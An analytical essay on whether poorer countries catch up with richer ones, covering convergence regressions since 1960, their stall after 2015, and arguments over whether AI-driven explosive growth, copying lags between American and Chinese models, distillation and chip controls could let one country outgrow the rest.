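Economists usually explained the lack of overall convergence by pointing to other differences between rich and poor countries. In 1992 Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found that poorer American states caught up with richer ones at about 2% a year, and that countries did so at a similar rate after allowing for differences in schooling and government policy. Gregory Mankiw, David Romer and David Weil found a comparable result the same year after allowing for differences in investment, population growth and schooling. Barro later called 2% a year an "iron law".

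Even with conditional convergence, a country can remain permanently poorer than the leader. Suppose a country's investment and schooling can support a quarter of the leader's income per person. If the country starts at an eighth, it will grow faster than the leader until it reaches a quarter, and then grow at the same rate. The 2% rate is the speed at which a country approaches its own long-run path, which may be far below the leader's.

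### The reversal around 2000

Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, repeated the unconditional test with 25 more years of data. For each starting year from 1960 to 2007, they compared countries' income per person, adjusted for price differences, with their growth over the next ten years. They left out very small countries and those that at some point got at least three-quarters of their output from natural resources.

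"Converging to Convergence" estimates the slope of countries' growth in income per person against their initial income. A negative slope means that poorer countries tended to grow faster. The slope was roughly flat in the 1960s, moved towards divergence in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and was about +0.5% for 1985–1995. It fell steadily from about 1990, reaching −0.7% for 2005–2015 and −0.76% in the decade after 2007. The spread of incomes between countries also began to narrow in the early 2000s.

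The richest quarter of countries grew fastest in the 1980s and has grown slowest since 2000. Growth sped up in all three other quarters in the 1990s and early 2000s, which counts against the idea that countries catch up only once they pass some income threshold.

The earlier divergence came largely from countries whose incomes collapsed. When Kremer and colleagues removed countries whose income fell over a ten-year period, the divergence of the late 1970s and early 1980s disappeared, while the later convergence remained. Removing countries because they did badly repeats Baumol's mistake if the aim is to measure the average, but it helps locate the cause. If early leads compounded, rich countries should have pulled away from poor countries that were growing normally.

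Policies, schooling and institutions also became more alike. Of the 20 such measures that Kremer and colleagues could compare over time, 17 converged. To connect this to income, they used a standard statistical identity:

unconditional slope = conditional slope + (effect of a policy on growth) × (how much better the policy is in richer countries)

Suppose the conditional slope is −1 and the last term is 1. If the policy's effect on growth is 1.5, the unconditional slope is +0.5. If the effect falls to 0.3, the unconditional slope becomes −0.7, although poor countries approach their own paths no faster than before.

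Kremer and colleagues found that richer countries still had better policies, by about the same margin for a given income difference, but that those policies predicted growth much less well. In 1985, a score one standard deviation higher on a political rights index predicted growth 0.6 percentage points a year faster over the next decade. By 2005–2015 the index predicted almost no difference in growth. One possible reason is that terrible policies hurt growth, but improving policies that are already tolerable matters little. Another is that researchers in the 1990s tested so many variables on so few countries that some of their results were flukes.

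Kremer and colleagues regard the reversal as inconsistent with growth models that predict long-run divergence, including Romer's 1986 model. Their conclusion is fair for versions in which each country learns only from itself. But a model with increasing returns can also produce convergence if knowledge crosses borders. The reversal therefore shows that the forces closing leads were stronger than any forces widening them, though such widening forces may still have existed.

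Patel, Subramanian and Sandefur (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, found the same reversal in several datasets and dated it to the mid-1990s. They attributed it more to faster growth in developing countries than to slower growth in rich ones. Their earlier post for the Center for Global Development, *Everything You Know about Cross-Country Convergence Is (Now) Wrong*, shows the pattern with a simple count of countries. Of the 43 countries that the World Bank classed as low-income in 1990, 65% had since grown faster than the high-income average, as had 82% of the 62 middle-income countries.

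Even so, convergence was slow. According to the post, a slope of −0.5% means the average poor country would take 140 years to reach half the income of a rich one, but this is true only for a country that starts at a quarter of the rich country's income. One that starts at a sixteenth would only reach a quarter in that time. Mendez (2026), in *Beta and Sigma Convergence Across Countries*, estimates the speed since 2000 at only 0.36% a year, which implies a half-life of about 190 years.

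### Does each country have its own destination?

Acemoglu and Molina (2021), in *Converging to Converge?*, argue that the reversal is a product of the method. Countries differ in lasting ways that no dataset fully captures. Acemoglu and Molina say that ignoring these differences biases the slope towards zero by an amount that can change over time. When they give each country its own constant in the regression, known as a fixed effect, they find no major change in convergence since 1960.

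Kremer and colleagues confirm this result but say it measures how fast countries return to their own normal income levels, not whether they catch up with the leader. Suppose a country's income stays at a tenth of the leader's for 60 years, except when droughts cut it by 10% and it quickly recovers. A regression with fixed effects would show fast convergence because of these recoveries, even though the country makes no lasting gain on the leader. In the actual data, this method gives a convergence rate of at least 10% a year throughout the period, when relative income gaps were clearly not closing that fast.

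Estimates that let the constants change from decade to decade show that they too have moved closer together since 1990. After Acemoglu and Molina showed that these constants were not unstable, Kremer and colleagues withdrew an earlier statement that they were.

The plain regression is more useful for judging whether leads compound, because that question is about the gap between countries. Acemoglu and Molina's criticism is a stronger objection to the explanation based on policies. With fixed effects, they find no weakening of the link between institutions and growth, and the estimated effect of democracy has, if anything, grown slightly.

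### The choice of starting date

Paul Johnson and Chris Papageorgiou find no unconditional convergence since 1960. This is consistent with Kremer and colleagues' findings, because a slope measured over the whole period averages decades of flat or widening gaps with about two decades of narrowing ones. In VoxEU's *It’s too soon for optimism about convergence*, Johnson and Papageorgiou objected that the convergence was weak and that it appeared in periods such as 1995 to 2010, which included the dot-com crash and a global recession. The American Economic Association's *The convergence hypothesis* (2020) summarises their view that countries like Japan are exceptions and that most low-income countries have failed to sustain their growth spurts.

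Kremer and colleagues replied that the trend had lasted 25 years and did not depend on resource-rich countries, but they admitted that it could be temporary. Evidence since then supports Johnson and Papageorgiou's caution.

Cust, Collier and Rivera-Ballesteros argue in *Are the Poorest Catching Up?* that many of the poorest countries kept falling behind even while the regressions showed convergence on average. The estimates are compatible with this. Patel and colleagues found that middle-income countries grew fastest after 2000, and in Kremer and colleagues' data the trend toward convergence is stronger without sub-Saharan Africa.

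### Convergence from above

A gap can also close because countries near the top grow slowly. In *Convergence from Above*, Imam (2026) estimated the income each country's investment, population growth and schooling would predict, then tracked countries whose actual income was higher. His examples include Japan in the late 1980s and parts of southern Europe before the euro crisis. A country one standard deviation further above its predicted income grew about two percentage points a year more slowly over the next five years.

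In Imam's preferred estimate, compression near the top of the income distribution accounts for close to a third of measured convergence between 1960 and 2019. In his account, a country falls back because its fundamentals no longer support its income, not simply because rich countries grow slowly. Its workforce may have aged, for example, or its productivity growth may have weakened.

Some of this pattern would appear even without any real decline, since an unusually good year tends to precede a more ordinary one. Imam tried to limit this problem by using five-year periods and leaving each observation out when predicting its own income, but he acknowledges that some of it remains. The one-third figure is therefore rough. If it is about right, a good part of the narrowing since 1960 came from leaders losing ground for their own reasons, and we can learn little from that part about how well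 followers can copy.

### Factories and the rest of the economy

Dani Rodrik reported in 2013 that manufacturing had been converging unconditionally all along. In his data on more than 100 countries, output per worker in factories rose faster where it started lower, and the gap between countries, measured in logarithms, closed by about 2% to 3% a year. He reasoned that this happened because manufacturers compete with foreign producers and can adopt their methods fairly easily. Whole economies failed to converge because poor countries employed few people in factories and moved workers into them slowly.

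Rodrik's figures mostly covered formal firms and missed many small workshops. Berthold Herrendorf, Richard Rogerson and Ákos Valentinyi later assembled data meant to cover all manufacturing workers and found no such convergence after 1990. Both results could be true if large factories adopt foreign methods while most manufacturing workers stay in small, unproductive businesses. In that case technology reaches poor countries but few people work with it, which is similar to what Comin and Mestieri found about intensity of use.

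### The stall since the mid-2010s

Catch-up seems to have ended around 2015. According to Today in the Markets, the spread of income per person across 204 countries fell in the 2000s and then levelled off in the mid-2010s. Between 2015 and 2022, a country's income was essentially unrelated to how fast it grew, and between 2019 and 2022 poorer countries grew more slowly than richer ones. Kremer and colleagues' last ten-year window began in 2007, so it covers only the first part of this change.

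About one in four developing economies had lower income per person at the end of 2025 than in 2019, while nearly all advanced economies had higher (World Bank, January 2026). Nearly half of developing economies had not narrowed the gap with wealthy economies since 2019, according to World Bank findings reported by Fortune in June (2026). The June edition of the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) projects nearly a decade of lost convergence for developing economies other than China and India.

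Headline growth rates make this harder to see. The bank expects total output in 2026 to grow by 3.2% in developing economies outside China and by 1.5% in advanced ones. Part of that gap reflects faster population growth in the developing group, and India, at 6.6%, raises the group's average.

China and India have kept gaining on the United States. India's output per person rose from 10.4% of the American level in 2016 to 13.6% in 2026. Lee describes this progress in living standards as slow because it amounts to only about 0.3 percentage points a year. But the ratio of American to Indian output per person fell from 9.6 to 7.4, or about 2.7% a year, which is almost exactly China's pace since 2021. India gains fewer percentage points because it started much lower. Brazil, by contrast, fell from 31% of the American level in 2011 to 26% in 2019 and has stayed there.

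The two countries strongly affect some measures of convergence and barely affect others. A regression that counts every country once includes well over a hundred countries, so these two can't have produced the convergence of the 2000s. In the World Bank's group averages, or in any measure weighted by population, they can hide the trend in other countries. The Global Development Institute at the University of Manchester calls the trend without them "hidden divergence" and finds that convergence among the countries of the Global South has stalled since 2015.

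In January 2026 Patel and colleagues published *We Were Wrong About Convergence*. Economists disagree about what ended the catch-up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Convergence*, from November 2026, attributes the earlier gains to commodity booms, supply chains that brought in poorer countries, and capital inflows. It argues that the international conditions that helped late industrialisers have since worsened, as governments increasingly treat trade and technology as security matters. The pandemic and the 2026 energy crisis added to the damage. These causes could all have ended the catch-up without the leaders' growth feeding on itself, and the advanced economies as a group have been growing at under 2% a year.

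### Large countries and fast frontiers

These regressions test only some kinds of compounding. They relate growth to income per person, whereas in g = kY^e growth depends on total output. They count Luxembourg as a leader and India as a follower, although India's total output is many times larger. A slope of zero is therefore weak evidence on whether larger economies grow faster.

Weighting countries equally also hides changes in the gaps between particular rivals. Kremer and colleagues found that convergence among the richest 40% of countries, which had been strong between 1965 and 1995, had stopped by 2005–2015. Lee's figures show Britain's output per person falling from 81% of the American level in 2016 to 72% in 2026, and Japan's from 86% in the early 1990s to 63%. The American lead over several rich countries has been growing, while the average poor country was, for a time, catching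 up. The regression can't show whether size or technology explains this.

In Nelson and Phelps's model, gaps also narrow when the frontier grows more slowly, even if followers copy no better than before. This may partly explain the narrowing after 2000. For a follower that closes 4% of the gap each year, the ratio of the frontier's level to its own would settle at 1.25 if the frontier grew 1% a year, but at 3.5 if it grew 10%. The data since 1960 don't show how well followers would keep up with 10% growth, because the richest countries as a group have never sustained it.

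## The argument that AI would let the largest economy outgrow the rest

Some researchers expect AI to bring growth of 10% a year or more. In an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, Tom Davidson argues that the country leading in AI could end up producing almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking international rules. He calls the essay speculative. The argument has five steps:

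1. AI that can do almost any work makes growth superexponential.
2. When growth is superexponential, a larger trading bloc grows faster than a smaller one.
3. A country or bloc with more than half of world output can therefore outgrow everyone else combined.
4. It can afford to stop trading with the others.
5. It can stop them from copying its technology.

### Labour that output can buy

A rich economy can buy machines more easily than it can add workers, so in Solow's model each extra machine adds less output than the last. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could add labour by using its output to build more of them. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe this as production in which machines can self-replicate.

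Suppose machines do all the work in a country and each year produce output worth 30% of their cost. If the country reinvests 40% of that output and 5% of the machines wear out each year, its economy grows by 7% a year (0.3 × 0.4 − 0.05). A country with twice as many machines also grows by 7%, so it stays twice as large. Being able to buy more labour with output therefore speeds up growth, but does not by itself make a lead compound.

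Growth accelerates if technology also improves. If better designs raise the machines' yearly output to 60% of their cost, growth rises to 19%. A lead in total output compounds if the larger economy makes such improvements sooner and keeps them to itself.

### One model, many copies

AI also has a source of increasing returns that human labour lacks. A company can train a model once and then run as many copies as it has chips for. The research group Epoch AI notes that developers often train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen.

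Let T be the compute a company spends on training a model, I the compute it spends on running copies, and f(T, I) the useful work they do. Epoch AI makes two assumptions. One is that twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work, so f(T, I) = h(T) × I, where h(T) is how much work the model does per unit of running compute. The other is that developers can make up for less training with more computing at the time of use, for example by having the model try a problem several times and keeping the best answer. Dividing T by any number x and multiplying I by x^c then leaves the work unchanged:

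f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

Setting x equal to T gives

f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c) = h(1) × I × T^c

Useful work is therefore proportional to I × T^c, and doubling both kinds of compute multiplies it by 2^(1 + c). Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Doubling both would then quadruple the work, compared with multiplying it by about 2.8 if c were 0.5.

These returns can't continue forever, because at some point more training no longer makes a model better at a given task. If AI labour becomes cheaper as it becomes abundant, the value of the work also rises less than its quantity, an effect Epoch AI leaves out of the calculation.

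If c is 1 in the formula and each country trains its own model, a leader with twice the follower's chips gets four times as much work done as the follower. But if the follower runs the leader's model on its own chips, the leader gets only twice as much done. A trained model is non-rival, so everyone who can use it benefits from the increasing returns to training.

### AI that improves AI

AI can also do the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1966 that an ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

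The idea production function shows when this leads to accelerating growth. Let A be the quality of AI software and H the number of chips doing research. If software that is twice as good gets twice as much research out of each chip, research input is A × H, and

dA/dt = c × (A × H)^m × A^p

The growth rate of A is then c × H^m × A^(m + p − 1), where c is again a constant. With a fixed number of chips, growth accelerates if m + p is above 1. If m is 1, any p above zero is enough, but with a p of −2, as the economy-wide evidence suggests, each doubling of software quality cuts the growth rate to a quarter.

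Better software can also raise output, which pays for more chips. If each 1% improvement in software leads to b% more chips, the condition becomes m × (1 + b) + p > 1. With m at 1 and p at −2, b has to be above 2, so doubling the quality of software would have to more than quadruple the number of chips.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to several research sectors that make one another more productive. In its model, growth becomes superexponential if the combined feedback between research sectors and from output to research is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors makes output infinite within six years. This result is best read as a sign that growth could accelerate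 within years instead of decades.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs, and 80% for building more chips. Software improvements are the quickest to make. Building more chips requires factories, which makes progress slower and easier for other countries to see.

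### Tasks that hold the economy back

The main objection to explosive growth is that an economy needs many kinds of work, and plenty of one kind doesn't make up for a shortage of another. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued this in 2019, but also found that growth could explode if AI automated all production and research. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert, and this limits how much faster computers raise productivity.

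Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much these "weak links" matter. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The formula applies when σ is below 1.

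| Tasks with infinite productivity | Share of costs | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all paid labour | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Almost everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, even AI that was infinitely good at half of all paid work would raise output by less than a fifth. At a σ of 0.75, the gain would be enormous by historical standards. But either gain would happen once and would not compound. Growth keeps accelerating only if AI takes over more and more tasks.

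Jones and Tonetti simulate two ways automation might spread. If machines improve as fast as they have across American business, growth in income per person rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some of the essential tasks.

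In a simplified version of the model, the exponent e in the equation g = kY^e is about −0.05 for the business scenario and 1.06 for the computer scenario. If countries did not share what they learned, a lead would fade very slowly in the first scenario and compound in the second.

Jones and Tonetti's figures are preliminary and depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks were automated in each decade. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation in American business by a factor of two, machines' estimated minimum lead over workers in annual productivity growth would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

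Other estimates cover a shorter period. Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and arrived at 0.7 points. We can infer little from either estimate about what would happen if AI could do nearly all work.

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. The Bayesian Investor blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a similar objection. Its author expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, about three times as fast as in Jones and Tonetti's computer scenario, because he expects automation to come sooner. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode once the last weak links are gone, so the two sides mostly disagree about how long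 that will take and whether some tasks will always need people.

Even a temporary bottleneck can give a leading country's rivals time to catch up. If AI can design a robot in a day but a factory takes two years to build, a country with excellent AI and few factories can't quickly turn its lead in AI into a lead in total output, and its rivals can use those two years to improve their own AI.

### Why more than half of world output matters

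Davidson begins with countries that neither trade nor share technology. He imagines a leader whose total output is 50% larger than a follower's, which puts it 14 years ahead if both grow at 3% a year. If growth later accelerates until output doubles every two years, the same 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings. The leader then produces 128 times as much as the follower, or more than 99% of their combined output.

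Trade weakens this argument. The United States produces about 25% of world output at market exchange rates, and all other countries together produce about three times as much. If those countries traded and shared technology with one another, then with e equal to 1 their combined economy would grow about three times as fast as an isolated United States, which would fall behind. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

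By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5% of world output. That narrow majority depends on using market exchange rates. Adjusting for price differences lowers the American share to about 15%, which alone would bring the group down to around 40%, and makes China's total output larger than America's. If size makes growth accelerate, the argument could favour China, especially if further progress depends more on factories than on software. Davidson himself says China could pass half of world output if it led in AI.

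### What Britain's rise implies

Davidson thinks the United States could produce more than half of world output on its own because of its lead in AI. He points out that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%.

Davidson's source shows Britain's share of world output rising from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, but most of that period came before the Industrial Revolution. Angus Maddison estimates that the share had already reached 3% by 1700. The table repeats Davidson's calculation for different periods. For each one, it increases the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by the same factor as Britain's ratio rose.

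| Period in Britain | Rise in British output relative to the rest of the world | American share, starting at 25% | American share, starting at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1900 | 8 times | 73% | 59% |
| 1700–1870 | 3.2 times | 52% | 36% |
| 1820–1870 | 1.9 times | 39% | 25% |

Only the 400-year comparison gives a figure near 70%. A rise like the one from 1700 to 1870 would bring the United States to just over half at market exchange rates, and one like Britain's fastest fifty years would leave it well short of that.

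The British record provides little evidence that the United States could come to produce most of the world's output, but it doesn't rule this out, because AI could have a larger effect than steam power did. To go from a quarter of world output to half, the United States would have to triple its output relative to everyone else's. That would take 11 years if it grew ten percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world, but almost 90 years at the pace Britain gained on the rest of the world between 1820 and 1870.

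### The cost of cutting trade

No country can make everything an advanced economy needs. To make chips on its own, the United States would have to reproduce ASML's knowledge of printing circuits, along with the work of many other suppliers. Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade would be expensive, perhaps cutting every country's output to a third of its previous level.

He replies that the loss could be brief. A country whose output has fallen to a third of its previous level needs about 1.6 doublings to recover. At today's pace of about one doubling every 30 years, this would take nearly half a century. If output doubled every year, it would take about 19 months. The leader might also avoid most of the loss by separating gradually, or by threatening to separate to get better terms of trade.

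This reply works only if growth is already very fast when trade stops. It also assumes that both sides lose the same share of their output. Suppose a bloc starts with 60% of world output, and separation cuts its production to a third but everyone else's only to a half. The two sides then produce the same amount, so the bloc no longer has a majority. Losses could easily be unequal, because some countries make parts that are much harder to replace than those made elsewhere.

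### Why the leader's own companies would spread its technology

Davidson finds the objection about copying the most convincing. Followers can study the leader's products, learn from its published research and perhaps use its AI systems. The leader could try to prevent this, but its companies would earn more by selling abroad.

His example is a German factory. Suppose American companies have the best AI, but most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. Selling AI services to German manufacturers would be very profitable, because the AI could show their workers how to build better robots with the machines they already have. The new robots would be in Germany, where the government could tax the business. If several American companies competed for the work, the Germans might also keep most of the profit.

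The US government could ban such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose the customers to Chinese competitors. Cutting off other democracies would also make Americans poorer and conflict with many of their values. Davidson therefore thinks a single country would probably make the effort needed to outgrow the rest only if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to control the economy. He considers it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing restrictions on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

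A successful bloc might not stay united. If countries with 51% of world output outgrow the other 49%, the members with most of the bloc's output could later outgrow their partners in the same way. Countries that foresee this may refuse to join. Davidson answers that a shared ideology or binding agreements could hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

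He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop diffusion. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort, or whether it would give the leader more than 90% of world output. The essay leaves out military force. North Korea's nuclear weapons protect it from a country whose economy is about a thousand times larger, so an enormous lead in output does not necessarily let one country control another.

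Davidson separately argues that a country with only a temporary lead could use it to claim most of the solar system's energy and materials. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Claiming these resources could make the lead last, whereas it would otherwise disappear once the country reached the limits of technology and others caught up. But a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, in which case space would preserve its lead without increasing it.

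### Could a lead of a few months be enough?

In a reply to the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues that Davidson expects too much from diffusion because copying happens at human speed. If AI made the leader's technology advance 100 times faster, six months would bring 50 years of normal progress. A rival's engineers might need those six months just to take apart one product and work out how to make it. Spying would also become harder, because fewer people would know the important secrets.

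In terms of Nelson and Phelps's model, this disagreement is about whether copying speeds up as much as frontier growth. If the frontier grows 2% a year and a follower closes 4% of the gap each year, the ratio of the frontier's technology to the follower's settles at 1.5. If the frontier grows 100 times as fast, the ratio settles at 51 if copying doesn't speed up, but stays at 1.5 if copying also becomes 100 times as fast.

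Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, which should speed up copying about as much as it speeds up invention. He also expects software progress to slow eventually, which would give other countries access to roughly equal AI while the leader is still building factories. Kokotajlo answered that AI six months behind would be far too weak during a rapid acceleration, and that the leader might sabotage its rivals before they caught up.

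The speed of building factories may matter even more. A country with a quarter of the world's factories and equipment would have to triple its stock to match everyone else's, assuming theirs did not grow. To do this in six months, it would have to double its stock in less than four. Kokotajlo thinks even a small country could succeed with a large enough head start, but one with 1% of the world's capital would have to double it about every four weeks to match the rest in six months. Davidson estimates that the doubling time would be around a year when AI first became able to do almost all human work.

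A single company would find it even harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson considers one that starts with a trillion dollars of equipment and has nine months before its rivals catch up in AI. It would need to double its equipment every month to exceed the 400 trillion dollars' worth in the rest of the world. He thinks growth this fast is unlikely but plausible, partly because AI might improve a great deal before the nine months begin.

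A lead of months could therefore be decisive if AI led almost immediately to factories that reproduced themselves within weeks. If doubling took closer to a year, followers would have time to obtain similar AI and use their own factories, and the outcome would again depend on diffusion.

### Faster research at one company

There is now evidence that AI speeds up AI research. METR, which evaluates advanced AI, studied Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it has historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. They now expect AI that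 can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

Anthropic has said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which requires AI to make overall progress twice as fast as before. After reading METR's report, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had probably already crossed that threshold.

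These findings support the idea that AI can help to improve AI, and they make a rapid acceleration much more plausible than it was when Davidson published his essay. They do not show that total output is growing faster, or that one country is growing increasingly far ahead of another. METR's estimate covers only one company's progress in AI, and advanced economies are still growing slowly. A doubling in the pace of research would lead to continuing acceleration only if better AI kept speeding up the research that follows.

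The estimate is also compatible with very different outcomes for rivals. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind an American one. If only the American developer doubles its pace, the gap in capability widens. If both double their pace, the gap stays the same, although the Chinese developer would now cover that distance in three months instead of six. The Chinese developer could then close the gap by learning from American models.

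## Copying between rival AI powers

Faster growth at the frontier leaves followers further behind unless they also copy faster. In Nelson and Phelps's model, the ratio of the frontier's technology to the follower's settles at 1 + g/u, where g is the frontier's growth rate and u is the share of the gap that the follower closes each year. The table shows what happens if AI raises frontier growth from 2% to 20% a year.

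| Frontier growth (g) | Share of gap closed each year (u) | Ratio | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1.5 | 20 years |
| 20% | 4% | 6 | 9 years |
| 20% | 8% | 3.5 | 6 years |
| 20% | 40% | 1.5 | 2 years |

If the frontier advances ten times as fast but the speed of copying doesn't change, the follower's technology falls from two-thirds of the frontier's level to one-sixth, although its time lag shrinks by more than half. If copying also becomes ten times as fast, the follower stays at two-thirds of the frontier's level.

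Followers do worse in the version of the model that limits the speed of copying. A follower that can grow by at most 6% a year through copying keeps pace with a frontier growing at 2% a year, but if the frontier grows at 20%, the gap widens without limit.

AI models are a good test of whether copying can keep up, because the technology is changing fast and rival developers are trying hard to match each other.

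### How many months behind the followers are

Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the models' internal numerical values so that anyone with the hardware can run and adapt them. The strongest open-weight models now come from China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the release date of each major open-weight model with the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

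| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Year | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 2026 | 175 |

These lags have shown no clear trend since 2024, but they grow between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open-weight model was then about three months behind the best Chinese one, so the American lead belongs to a few companies with closed models.

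Epoch AI's figures are similar. It put the average open-weight lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for the period since January 2026. Over the same time, the gap on its index of AI capabilities grew from about seven points to eight. It also finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is almost seven months of progress. The measured lag is shorter, probably because frontier scores rise in jumps, and the first closed model to reach a given score often exceeds it by several points.

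Chinese models have been further behind on average. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The comparison only includes models up to December 2025.

The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity skills and about seven months in understanding photos of furniture assembly.

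A single release can also change the measured gap considerably. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest gap at almost ten months, in December 2024, when DeepSeek's V3 matched Claude 3 Opus. Yet *How far behind are open models?* finds the narrowest gap a month later, when DeepSeek released R1. The trend therefore depends on which of these models it is measured from.

Some reports describe the race as almost even. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by Business Today (2026), concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. A small difference in score can represent months of work, though, and rankings vary between indexes. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the testing company Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55 in October, behind only Claude Opus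 5.5 at 58. On the Artificial Analysis index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind when its weights were released.

A lag of four to seven months is still very short by historical standards. If the frontier grows at 20% a year and a follower that only copies stays four months behind, the formula gives a u of about 290% a year, more than 70 times the 4% in the table. The true figure is lower because Chinese developers also do their own research, and the estimate applies only to AI models.

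### Published methods, skilled staff and distillation

Just learning that a method works can save a follower many failed experiments. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce, because it included a graph showing how their performance improved when they used more computing power to answer. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025.

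Some quick imitations are further behind than they look. Fast Company Middle East reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Claude Opus, and that many people on social media called it a cheap alternative to Opus. But GLM-5 scored almost nine points below Claude Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's index, a gap equal to more than half a year of progress at the frontier's average pace. Others soon compressed GLM-5 into a version that could run offline on a local computer.

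Copying also takes people who can work out how a rival built its model, and China has many of them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, around 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. If the past decade's trend continues, researchers based in China could outnumber those based in the United States by two to one by 2028. When researchers change employers, they take unpublished know-how with them, as Samuel Slater did when he left the English cotton industry. However, these figures don't measure how many researchers learned their trade in a rival's laboratory.

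Distillation is a more direct way to copy. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without ever seeing the stronger model's weights. Google has long complained about companies that design their questions to draw out a model's reasoning as well as its conclusions.

OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. Both companies forbid customers to use the models' answers to build competing ones.

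It is unclear how much distillation contributes to the progress of Chinese models, and benchmark results can't settle the question. Distilled models might well do better on public tests than on private ones, but so would models tuned to the public tests.

Distillation can't take a follower past the model it copies. It also depends on access to that model. The leading companies could restrict access, but only by turning away customers.

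### Chips and money

Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, is much harder to copy than a method. The main source of figures is the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). The council advises the US president and argues in the report for the administration's policies. It excludes AI that could do everything people can, so its figures describe the present competition rather than the explosive growth that Davidson considers.

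The council puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 74% in May 2025. The underlying dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so the true share could be quite different. Chinese developers train almost all their models on American hardware, which gives the US government some control over the supply.

The US government restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, and tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. Their effect is difficult to measure from the performance of Chinese models. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the controls began, so it has no baseline from before them. Without the controls, Chinese models might have caught up completely, or they might have stayed about as far behind for other reasons.

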